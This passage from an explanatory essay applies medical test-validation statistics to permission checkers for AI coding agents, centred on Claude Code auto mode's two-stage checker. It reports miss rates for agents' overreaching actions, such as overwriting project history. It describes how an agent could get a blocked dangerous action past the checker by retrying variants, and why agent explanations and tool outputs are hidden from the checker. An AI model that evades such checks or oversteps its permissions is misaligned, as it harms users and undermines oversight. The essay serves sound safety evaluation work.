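Luck also affects the threshold. If the riskiest deletion in the records happened to get 96% confidence, a developer might set the threshold at 96% and report that the rule stops everything dangerous, but the next dangerous deletion may get 97% and be allowed.

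Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested how small samples affect the choice of cutoff in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They used records of 44,503 people who had completed a depression questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. Across the whole group, the cutoff with the best combined sensitivity and specificity was 8 points, with a sensitivity of 80.4%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, as if each were a separate study, and chose the best cutoff for each. The cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21 points, and sensitivity, measured on the same 100 people used to choose the cutoff, was 6.4 percentage points too high on average.

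With 1,000 people in each sample, the cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11 and the excess fell to 1.8 points. When Levis and colleagues used a cutoff of 8 in every sample, the average error was less than one point at every sample size. A threshold calculated in advance from how bad each kind of error would be has the same advantage, because it isn't chosen using the cases it is tested on.

Some researchers design a rule to score perfectly on their own cases. *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults* describes a rule for head scans after a fall, built from the fewest predictors that gave 100% sensitivity. Because the researchers chose the predictors to reach 100%, that figure is weak evidence of how the rule will perform on new patients. AI safety filters have the same problem. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that screens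 requests to a language model, with an optional second check on some of the answers. After tuning, the second check helped slightly on the evaluation cases, but not consistently on cases the researchers had set aside.

Setting cases aside is the simplest protection, but it uses up cases that could have helped to build the rule, and a small test set gives an imprecise answer. Cowley and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which estimates the excess from the derivation set alone. For a threshold derived from 500 recorded deletions, it would work like this:

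1. Draw 500 deletions at random from the records, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Choose a threshold for this new sample by exactly the method used for the original one.
3. Measure that threshold's sensitivity on the new sample and on the original records, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this about 500 times and average the differences.

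The average difference is the "optimism", which the developer subtracts from the original result. If the thresholds have an average sensitivity of 93% on their own samples and 87% on the original records, the optimism is 6 points, and an original sensitivity of 92% should be reported as 86%. Deletions from a single task tend to go wrong together, so it would be better to draw whole tasks than single deletions.

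Bootstrapping can also show whether the choice of predictors was stable. *Internal Validation* (Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Kwong and Wells, 2016) reports that the developers of the syncope score repeated their selection in 500 bootstrap samples. The emergency department diagnosis was selected every time, but one measurement from the heart tracing was selected in only 82.4% of samples.

Bootstrapping works only if the developer can repeat every step of the derivation. A computer can choose a threshold 500 times, but rewriting a checker's instructions by hand that often is impractical, so a hand-tuned checker needs separate test cases. Bootstrapping also can't correct wrong labels or predict how well the rule will work for other teams.

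### Actions whose outcome nobody sees

When a rule stops an agent from deleting a branch, nobody finds out whether anyone would have needed it. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was abnormal.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the patients without a biopsy had cancer at the same rates, there were about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is

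67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

With agents, developers can often see the results of permitted actions but not what blocked actions would have done. Machine-learning researchers call such data "selective labels". A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where a threshold determines which outcomes are observed, and shows that learning from the accepted cases alone can be misleading. A developer who assumed that every block was correct would never discover that 190 of the 235 blocked deletions in the earlier table were acceptable.

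People also overlook harm from permitted actions. Suppose a team investigates all 235 blocked deletions and finds that 45 were dangerous, but hears about only one of the five dangerous deletions that went through. It would calculate a sensitivity of 45 in 46, or 98%, instead of the true 90%. Anthropic's later study of harm in real Claude Code sessions has a similar limitation. Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the study could not measure how much harm those systems had missed.

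Using a weaker standard for the cases that are hard to check does not help much. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test for clots, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. The equivalent for agents would be to have experts judge the blocked actions but count a permitted action as safe if nobody complained. In the study by Ban and colleagues, using different reference standards in this way was associated with a doubled odds ratio.

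### Replay, expert review and random audits

Running a blocked command in a sandbox, a copy of the project cut off from everything else, can show what the command would have done. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide whether to allow a command. Its system, Caper, saves the state of the sandbox, runs the proposed command with the network disconnected, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

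Researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without a report of the command's observed effects, and 1.0% with one. When the model was asked to predict the effects instead, harm fell, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A reviewer who only reads a blocked command may therefore also struggle to tell whether the block was necessary.

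A developer could replay blocked commands in the same way to help label them, although Wu and colleagues did not use Caper for this. The sandbox shows only one run, and a command may behave differently another time. It also can't safely reach outside systems, so replaying the deletion of a remote branch would require a copy of the server. Even then, the replay would confirm that the branch disappears but not show whether anybody needed it. If the rule relies on a sandbox report, labels based on the same report would bring back incorporation bias.

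People must therefore judge at least some of the cases. For both blocked and permitted actions, expert reviewers can read the conversation, inspect the branch and contact its authors. This takes too long for every action, so the developer should have them check a random sample of both kinds. The audit also lets the developer learn about dangerous actions without allowing them to go ahead.

Suppose that reviewers check a fifth of the 1,000 deletions in the earlier table, or 47 blocked and 153 permitted. On average they will find nine dangerous deletions among those blocked and one among those permitted. Multiplying both by five gives 45 and 5, and so the correct sensitivity of 90%. But only five of the 765 permitted deletions are dangerous, and about a third of such audits would find none, giving an estimate of 100%. An audit that found nine among the blocked deletions and two among the permitted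 ones would give 82%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in their corrected figures. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

Reviewers should spend most of their time on permitted actions, especially those where mistakes seem likely, such as deletions with confidence just above the threshold. The developer must record each action's chance of selection and give more weight to those that were less likely to be selected. Every permitted action needs some chance of being checked, or the audit will miss the mistakes that nobody expected.

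### What auto mode's permission checker sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the most detailed public figures for a permission checker on real actions. Many actions never reach the checker because Claude Code automatically allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those later. The checker handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

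In March, the checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of instructions, to which users could add their own rules. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to approve something. It also removed the output of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the checker could not determine whether the agent had looked up a job's number or invented it.

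The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word verdict. Actions it does not flag go ahead. In the second, the same model reconsiders each flagged action, reasoning before it decides. If it still flags the action, Claude Code blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another approach.

This process uses no confidence figure. The threshold is implicit in the instruction to err towards blocking, so nobody can say what probability of danger it corresponds to. A developer who calculated from the consequences of errors that the threshold should be 99.4% could set it only by rewording the instruction and measuring the result.

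Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of cases.

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real actions came from Anthropic's employees. The overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The synthetic leaks were generated attempts to send private data to outsiders. Stage two reduced the blocks among the 10,000 real actions from about 850 to 40, but it also released roughly five of the 52 overreaching actions that stage one had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it interpreted "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy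 a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### How good the evidence for auto mode is

Auto mode does best on the requirement about predictors, since the checker uses only information that exists before the action. The 10,000 real actions are also much closer to ordinary use than invented ones would be, though Anthropic's employees may work differently from its customers. Anthropic does not say how it established that these actions were acceptable. If ten of them were dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks would probably have been correct, leaving 32 needless ones, which would not change the overall conclusion.

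The 52 overreaching actions are a bigger problem. They and the 10,000 ordinary actions form a case-control set. Each overreaching action was included because somebody noticed it, so the set omits overreach that employees approved without thinking and nobody flagged later. If such actions are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%.

As with any case-control set, the share of permitted actions that are dangerous is unknown. The reported error rates imply that about one in 5,850 permitted actions is dangerous if one in 1,000 of all actions is, and about one in 580 if one in 100 of all actions is.

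Anthropic tuned stage one on the same 52 cases it used to report the miss rate, so the 6.6% for stage one is probably too low. The 17% for both stages may also be too low, because Anthropic used these cases to compare different choices of what the checker should see. The 6.6% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses, since three in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Anthropic does not say how it got the figure. It also does not report whether the people who labelled the cases agreed with each other or knew the checker's verdict.

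The sample of 52 real overreaching actions is about half the minimum of 100 that Ban and colleagues used, and it leaves a wide confidence interval around the 17% miss rate. The 1,000 synthetic leaks are numerous enough, but the checker missed them only a third as often as the real actions, so they are a poor substitute. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a later independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate.

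The March figures also come from an earlier version of the checker. By August 2026, Anthropic had given the checker more information, including whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and whether code is about to go to a public site.

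## How many dangerous actions a rule may miss

Anthropic judges whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable for a permission checker by comparing auto mode with what users did before. Auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for people who had been checking every action carefully. Medical researchers try to decide, before testing a rule, how many cases it may miss, because a disappointing result may otherwise tempt them to lower the standard.

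### Missed heart attacks

Doctors who send home a patient with chest pain can never be certain that the patient is safe. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of clinicians on how much risk they would accept. A "major adverse cardiac event" usually means death, a heart attack or a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery.

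In two later surveys, people at an emergency medicine conference answered the same question. *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) reports that 47% of 509 clinicians would accept a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, while 29% would accept 1% to 2%. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly the same answers from 126 people and describes both sets of results as similar to those of Than and colleagues.

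Between the two surveys, the American College of Emergency Physicians adopted a policy that accepts a rate of 1% to 2%. The committee's main reason, according to ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018), was that once the risk is as low as 2%, the harm from more testing may outweigh the harm from untreated disease. Weinstock and colleagues also cite an estimate that 1 in 164 patients admitted to hospital suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. That estimate covers hospital patients in general, who are probably sicker than most people with chest pain, but even a much lower rate would make it hard to justify admitting somebody to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk.

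The committee's target is better founded because it counts the harm on both sides. The surveys measured what doctors feel comfortable with, which may partly reflect a fear of lawsuits. One emergency physician objected to the policy, arguing that doctors who aim for 2% will end up above it. This is a good reason to require a safety margin when testing a rule, but not to set the target at zero.

*Emergency physicians' management of transient ischemic attack* reports a survey, with 801 responses from three countries, that asked doctors how sensitive a rule for patients with a recent mini-stroke should be. The median doctor wanted it to catch 97% of those who would have a stroke or die within a week.

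The two kinds of target are easy to confuse. The 1% to 2% is a share of the patients sent home, whereas sensitivity is a share of the patients who have the disease. The common belief that doctors miss 2% of heart attacks comes from a study of 10,689 patients, according to First10EM's *Stress Tests Part 1*, an article on a physician's blog. In that study, doctors sent home 19 people who had had a heart attack. Those 19 were about 2% of the patients with heart attacks, but less than 0.2% of all the patients.

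The difference is larger still for agents because dangerous actions are so rare. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are dangerous, only 0.1% of its permitted actions will be dangerous even with no rule, so a target of "under 1% of permitted actions" would be useless.

How the outcome is defined also affects whether a rule meets its target. In one test of a chest-pain score, 15 of the 870 patients it rated low-risk (1.7%) had a major adverse cardiac event, but only nine (1.0%) had a heart attack.

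### The 1.8% threshold behind PERC

The developers of PERC, the checklist for clots in the lungs, calculated their target from the harms of testing. In their paper on deriving the checklist, *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004), they used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate that a blood test does more harm than good if the chance of a clot is below 1.8%. The equivalent threshold in the branch example is about a 0.6% chance of danger, above which asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile.

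Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, explain how testing for a clot can harm patients. The blood test often gives false alarms, and a positive result leads to a scan. The scan exposes the patient to radiation and to a dye that can damage the kidneys, and treatment for a clot can cause serious bleeding. The paper cites an estimate that testing 10,000 patients whom PERC had cleared would find 30 clots but cause 73 adverse events, 36 of them fatal. The number of deaths is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 69.

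The 2004 study then tested the checklist on 1,427 low-risk patients from two hospitals. Of the patients it cleared, 1.4% had a clot, which is below the 1.8% target. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3.0%, so the true rate could easily have been above the target. In a smaller group at even lower risk, none of the cleared patients had a clot, but there were so few of them that the interval's upper limit was 6.2%.

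Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, set a stricter test. They rounded the threshold to 2% and required the upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, to fall below it. They expected the rule to clear a fifth of patients and about 1% of those cleared to have a clot, so they calculated that they would need 7,000 patients. They enrolled 8,138, of whom 1,666 had a low suspicion of a clot and none of the features on the checklist. Within 45 days, 16 of these patients (1.0%) had a clot or died. The upper limit was 1.6%, so the rule met its target. With a tenth as many patients and the same rate, the upper limit would have been above 4%.

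A target can also come from the best existing method. Freund and colleagues planned a trial in which a strategy using PERC could fail in at most 3% of patients, because that is the upper limit of the failure rate after a clear scan. The new strategy therefore had to be about as safe as accepted practice. For an agent, the target might be a human reviewer's miss rate, but that would be too lenient if the reviewer misses most dangerous actions.

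Some researchers combine these approaches. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a trial of a heart-attack test. The trial's planners considered a survey in which doctors would tolerate a miss rate of less than 1% and an analysis by Kline that supported 2%. Based partly on clinical judgement, they allowed the new approach to do up to 1.5 percentage points worse than usual care.

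### What 52 cases can show

Auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions, or about nine of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the checker's sensitivity could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. A developer who required a sensitivity of at least 80% could not conclude that the checker met that requirement, even though its estimated sensitivity is 83%.

A perfect score on a small test isn't conclusive either. If a rule's true sensitivity is 99%, its chance of catching all of n dangerous actions is 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 99%, the test must be large enough that a worse rule would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

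0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. If the rule misses one dangerous action, the smallest n is 473. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000.

| Sensitivity to show | Dangerous cases needed, no misses | Dangerous cases needed, one miss | Actions to record for the no-miss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
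| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

Medical researchers use the same kind of calculation to plan studies. Hess and colleagues wanted a chest-pain rule with a sensitivity close to 100%. They planned to enrol 1,200 patients, expecting about 120 to have heart disease that the rule should catch. If the rule caught all 120, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity would be 97%. Their two-sided interval is slightly stricter than the calculation above, and showing 99% sensitivity with it would take 368 cases without a miss.

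### When almost every action is harmless

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a permission checker has a sensitivity of 83% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, like auto mode's.

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocks the action | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Checker permits the action | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

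The checker misses 17 of the 100 dangerous actions. It also blocks about 400 acceptable actions, which is a very small share of all acceptable actions, but enough that only about 17% of its blocks are justified. If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous, about 68% of the same checker's blocks would be justified.

A user who learns that five out of six blocks are unnecessary may start to override them without checking. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's ordinary permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, but Anthropic also warns that people stop paying close attention.

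Auto mode reduces this problem by returning each block to the agent instead of the user, but this gives the agent another chance to get something dangerous past the checker. If an agent tried three versions of the same dangerous action, and the checker had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The checker would probably treat similar versions alike, so the real chance may be lower. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and stops it after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

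### Net benefit

Whether 17 misses and 400 needless blocks are a good result depends on how bad each one is. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to combine them into a single figure, the net benefit. For an agent, it is

net benefit = (dangerous actions stopped / all actions) − (acceptable actions stopped / all actions) × q / (1 − q)

where q is the lowest chance of danger at which stopping an action is worthwhile. The fraction q / (1 − q) is the harm of a needless block divided by the benefit of a justified one.

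*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains this fraction with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the predicted chance of cancer is at least 10%, so they accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so researchers can calculate net benefit across that range instead of agreeing on one number. A decision curve plots the results.

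In the branch example, a needless question costs 2 minutes and stopping a dangerous deletion saves 358. The fraction is therefore 2 / 358, or 1 / 179. If a block means asking a perfect reviewer, the checker's net benefit is

83 / 100,000 − (400 / 100,000) × (1 / 179) ≈ 0.00081

which is easier to read as 81 per 100,000 actions. The checker is worth as much as one that stops 81 dangerous actions and never blocks an acceptable one.

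The next table compares it with three alternatives. One uses only the first stage of auto mode's checker, which has a sensitivity of 93.4% and a false-block rate of 8.5%. The last column uses the earlier figure of 60,000 minutes for wrongly deleting customer records.

| Policy | Dangerous actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped | Net benefit per 100,000, branches | Net benefit per 100,000, customer records |
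|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 81 | 83 |
| First stage alone | 93.4 | 8,492 | 46 | 93 |
| Block everything | 100 | 99,900 | −458 | 97 |

For branches, the two-stage checker is the best of the four, and blocking everything is much worse than having no rule. For customer records, blocking everything is best, so the agent should ask every time.

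By the same figures, allowing everything is the best policy if stopping one dangerous action is worth fewer than about 5 needless blocks. The two-stage checker is best from there to about 780, the first stage alone from about 780 to 13,850, and blocking everything above that. These ranges are wide, so a developer needs only a rough idea of the losses to choose a policy. The boundaries would fall to about a tenth of these values if dangerous actions were ten times as common. They also rely on error rates from auto mode's small and imperfect test sets.

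Van Calster and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to reject fixed minimums for sensitivity. They point out that a minimum such as "at least 90% sensitivity", though it sounds reasonable, can require very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the number of false alarms. In the table, a 90% minimum would rule out the two-stage checker, which would be a mistake for branches because the first stage alone has little more than half the two-stage checker's net benefit there.

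They also object to choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is equivalent to how Chen and colleagues set their checker's threshold. Maximising this sum implicitly sets q equal to the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, this means counting a missed danger as about 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, whatever the actual losses.

A developer who can estimate losses should therefore use net benefit to choose between rules. A sensitivity target is still useful when nobody can estimate the loss, or when customers need a promise they can check. Before adopting a target, the developer should work out how many actions it will block needlessly.

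### Why a second stage loses sensitivity

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage never sees the dangerous actions that the first stage missed, so it cannot catch them, but it can release some that the first stage caught. The sensitivity of the whole checker is the first stage's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage keeps:

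93.4% × 88.9% ≈ 83%

The second stage therefore released about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it and about 95% of the acceptable ones, which is a good trade-off for branches. But a second stage of this kind can never raise sensitivity, however accurate it is.

The work-up for lung clots has the same structure. In the trial planned by Freund and colleagues, patients not cleared by PERC have a blood test, and those not cleared by the blood test have a scan. Each step can miss a patient who has a clot. If each of three steps caught 98% of the patients with clots who reached it, the sequence would catch only about 94% of all patients with clots.

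A developer should therefore set a sensitivity target for the whole sequence and a higher one for each stage. Two equally sensitive stages would each need to flag about 97.5% of the dangerous actions they receive to reach 95% together. The checker could instead block an action if either stage flags it. This would raise sensitivity, but the second stage would then add its own needless blocks instead of removing most of the first stage's.

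### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

Once a developer has a target, they can use conformal risk control to find a threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It works for any error that never becomes more frequent as the threshold becomes stricter, such as missing a dangerous action.

For the branch rule, the steps are as follows:

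1. Collect n dangerous deletions that played no part in building or tuning the rule, and record the agent's confidence that each was safe.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, a.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses, m, meaning the dangerous deletions with confidence above that threshold.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

With 52 cases and a target of 5%, m + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 53 = 2.65, so the rule may miss one case. Suppose the two highest confidence figures among the dangerous deletions were 98.7% and 97.2%. The developer would set the threshold at 97.2%, and only the deletion at 98.7% would exceed it and get through.

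The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next dangerous deletion, whose confidence nobody knows yet. If it comes from the same source as the other 52, it is equally likely to take any place when all 53 are ranked by confidence. It gets past the threshold only if it ranks first or second, which has a chance of at most 2 in 53, or 3.8%.

A target of 1% needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, 1 / (n + 1) is above 1%, so even a threshold that misses nothing fails the test in step 4. With 52 cases, the developer can't meet a target below 1 in 53, or about 1.9%, unless the agent asks about every deletion.

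Conformal risk control needs only 99 cases here, while showing 99% sensitivity took 299, because its guarantee holds only on average. It keeps the miss rate below the target when averaged over all the sets of cases the developer might have collected, but any particular set may give a threshold that is too lenient. With 52 cases and one permitted miss, there is about a 26% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. With 99 cases and no misses, there is about a 37% chance that it is above 1%. A developer who will set one threshold and use it for a year should prefer the larger number of cases.

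The method also does not limit how many safe actions are blocked. If the confidence figure barely separates dangerous deletions from safe ones, the threshold that meets the target will block almost every deletion.

The guarantee assumes that the recorded cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption, but ten deletions from one misunderstood task do not, nor do cases collected only because somebody noticed them. A new model, a new team, an attacker, or training that teaches the agent to report higher confidence can also break the assumption.

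Auto mode's checker has no confidence score, but the probability that its first stage assigns to the "allow" token might serve as one. Anthropic would need dangerous cases other than the original 52 to calibrate it.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early use of these ideas for machines that act. Researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind built it to help robots decide when to ask a person. In one example, somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

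KnowNo has a language model write several possible next steps for a robot as multiple-choice options, and uses the model's token probabilities as its confidence in each. The researchers used scenarios where they knew the right option to find a confidence cut-off low enough that the right option would pass it in, say, 85% of new scenarios. When the robot is in use, it carries out an option if that is the only one that passes, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

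KnowNo used conformal prediction, which guarantees how often a set of options contains the right one. Conformal risk control extends this older method to other kinds of error, including missed dangerous actions. KnowNo's guarantee covers the average over all scenarios. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions were dangerous, a permission checker could allow every action and still meet a 99% guarantee of that kind. To limit the share of dangerous actions that get through, the developer must calibrate on dangerous cases alone.

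*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to set the threshold at which a main language model stops acting alone and defers to a more cautious model or a human expert. The user chooses how often errors or safety violations may occur, and the method needs no access to the models' internal workings. Overman and Bayati tested it on models' answers, not on commands that delete files. A developer could use the same design for a permission checker, but would still have to collect the dangerous cases.

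## Testing a rule on cases it was not built on

A threshold that works on the cases used to set it may fail on others. External validation checks for this by applying the unchanged rule to new cases. Some medical rules that looked excellent where they were developed have done badly in such tests, and so have permission checkers in coding agents.

### Later cases, other places and other populations

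*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes external validation from internal validation, which tests a model on the population it was built from. Bootstrapping and setting cases aside at random are both internal, so neither shows whether a rule will work somewhere else. For an external validation, researchers usually test the rule on new patients, either later at the same hospital or at a different one. They may also test it on a different kind of patient, as they did when they tried the ankle rules on children.

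Each of these tests has a counterpart for agents. Agents also need a test with reworded requests, because a language model's decision can depend on the wording.

| What changes | Example from medicine | Counterpart for the branch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Later patients at the same hospital | Later sessions from the same teams |
| Place | Patients at another hospital | Other organisations' projects |
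| Population | Children instead of adults | Other tasks, such as cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster |
| How people supply information | Doctors who record a symptom differently | Users who phrase the same request differently |

Testing a rule on later sessions is easiest, because the developer already has the logs. It is also the least demanding test, because the same people are working on the same projects with the same habits. Where possible, it is better to change the organisation, the task and the wording one at a time, because a bad result is hard to explain if all three change at once.

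### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Syncope, or fainting, is usually harmless, but it sometimes results from an abnormal heart rhythm or internal bleeding, so doctors admit many patients who turn out to be fine. Under the San Francisco Syncope Rule, patients are high-risk if they have a history of heart failure, a low red blood cell count, an abnormal heart tracing, shortness of breath, or low blood pressure on arrival. Its developers chose these five criteria from 50 candidates using 684 visits to one teaching hospital. The rule caught 96% of the serious outcomes in those visits.

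Quinn, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *Prospective Validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, then tested it on 791 later visits to the same hospital. They excluded patients whose serious problem had already been found in the emergency department, because no rule is needed to identify them. The rule caught 52 of the remaining 53 serious outcomes, a sensitivity of 98% (95% confidence interval 89% to 100%), and its specificity was 56%.

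The next test took place at Montefiore Medical Center. Research assistants enrolled patients there round the clock from January 2005 to December 2006, according to Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018). *Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008) reports that the rule missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes among 713 patients. The rule's sensitivity was 74%, with a confidence interval from 61% to 84%. The intervals from the two hospitals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

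In San Francisco, about 0.3% of the patients whom the rule cleared had a serious outcome. At Montefiore, about 4% did, although serious outcomes were only slightly more common there. The rule's specificity was 57%, almost the same as before, so a hospital that tracked only false alarms would have seen no sign of the problem. Developers of agents could easily make this mistake, because users complain when a rule blocks a harmless action but may never notice when it allows a dangerous one.

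Doctors at Montefiore admitted 86% of the patients, compared with 59% in San Francisco, which suggests that Montefiore had sicker patients or more cautious doctors. The hospitals may also have read heart tracings differently. *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients*, the plan for a later study, notes that every published syncope study defined an abnormal tracing differently. Half of the 16 missed patients had an abnormal heart rhythm. The rule's developers later explained that its heart-tracing criterion covers every tracing and any heart monitoring in the emergency department, so a hospital that looked only at the first tracing would effectively be using a different rule.

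Another explanation in the same study plan is that the syncope rules were derived from a group that included patients whose serious problem was already obvious. A rule built that way may be good mainly at finding obvious problems. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Quinn and colleagues left such patients out of their test and the rule still did well.

The branch rule could fail for a similar reason if it used merge status as a predictor. Some teams merge a branch by combining all its changes into one new change, and Git, the usual software for managing branches, then still lists the branch as unmerged. If a rule derived at a company that merges in the ordinary way were applied to these teams, it would treat nearly all their finished branches as unfinished.

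### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, sells a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of it.

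*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a model developed by Epic on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could help most. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected by chance.

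Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. Epic also defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as a predictor. The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by clinical criteria as well as billing codes, and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

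Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct for its own definition of sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC.

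A permission checker could have the same flaw. If a developer labels an action as dangerous only when a user refused it, the checker may score well by predicting what users already catch. Users need it to protect them from actions they would approve by mistake.

Other hospitals got different results with Epic's first model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted how well the model would work there from one other hospital's test.

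### A threshold that did not travel

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. It did much better than the first version, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

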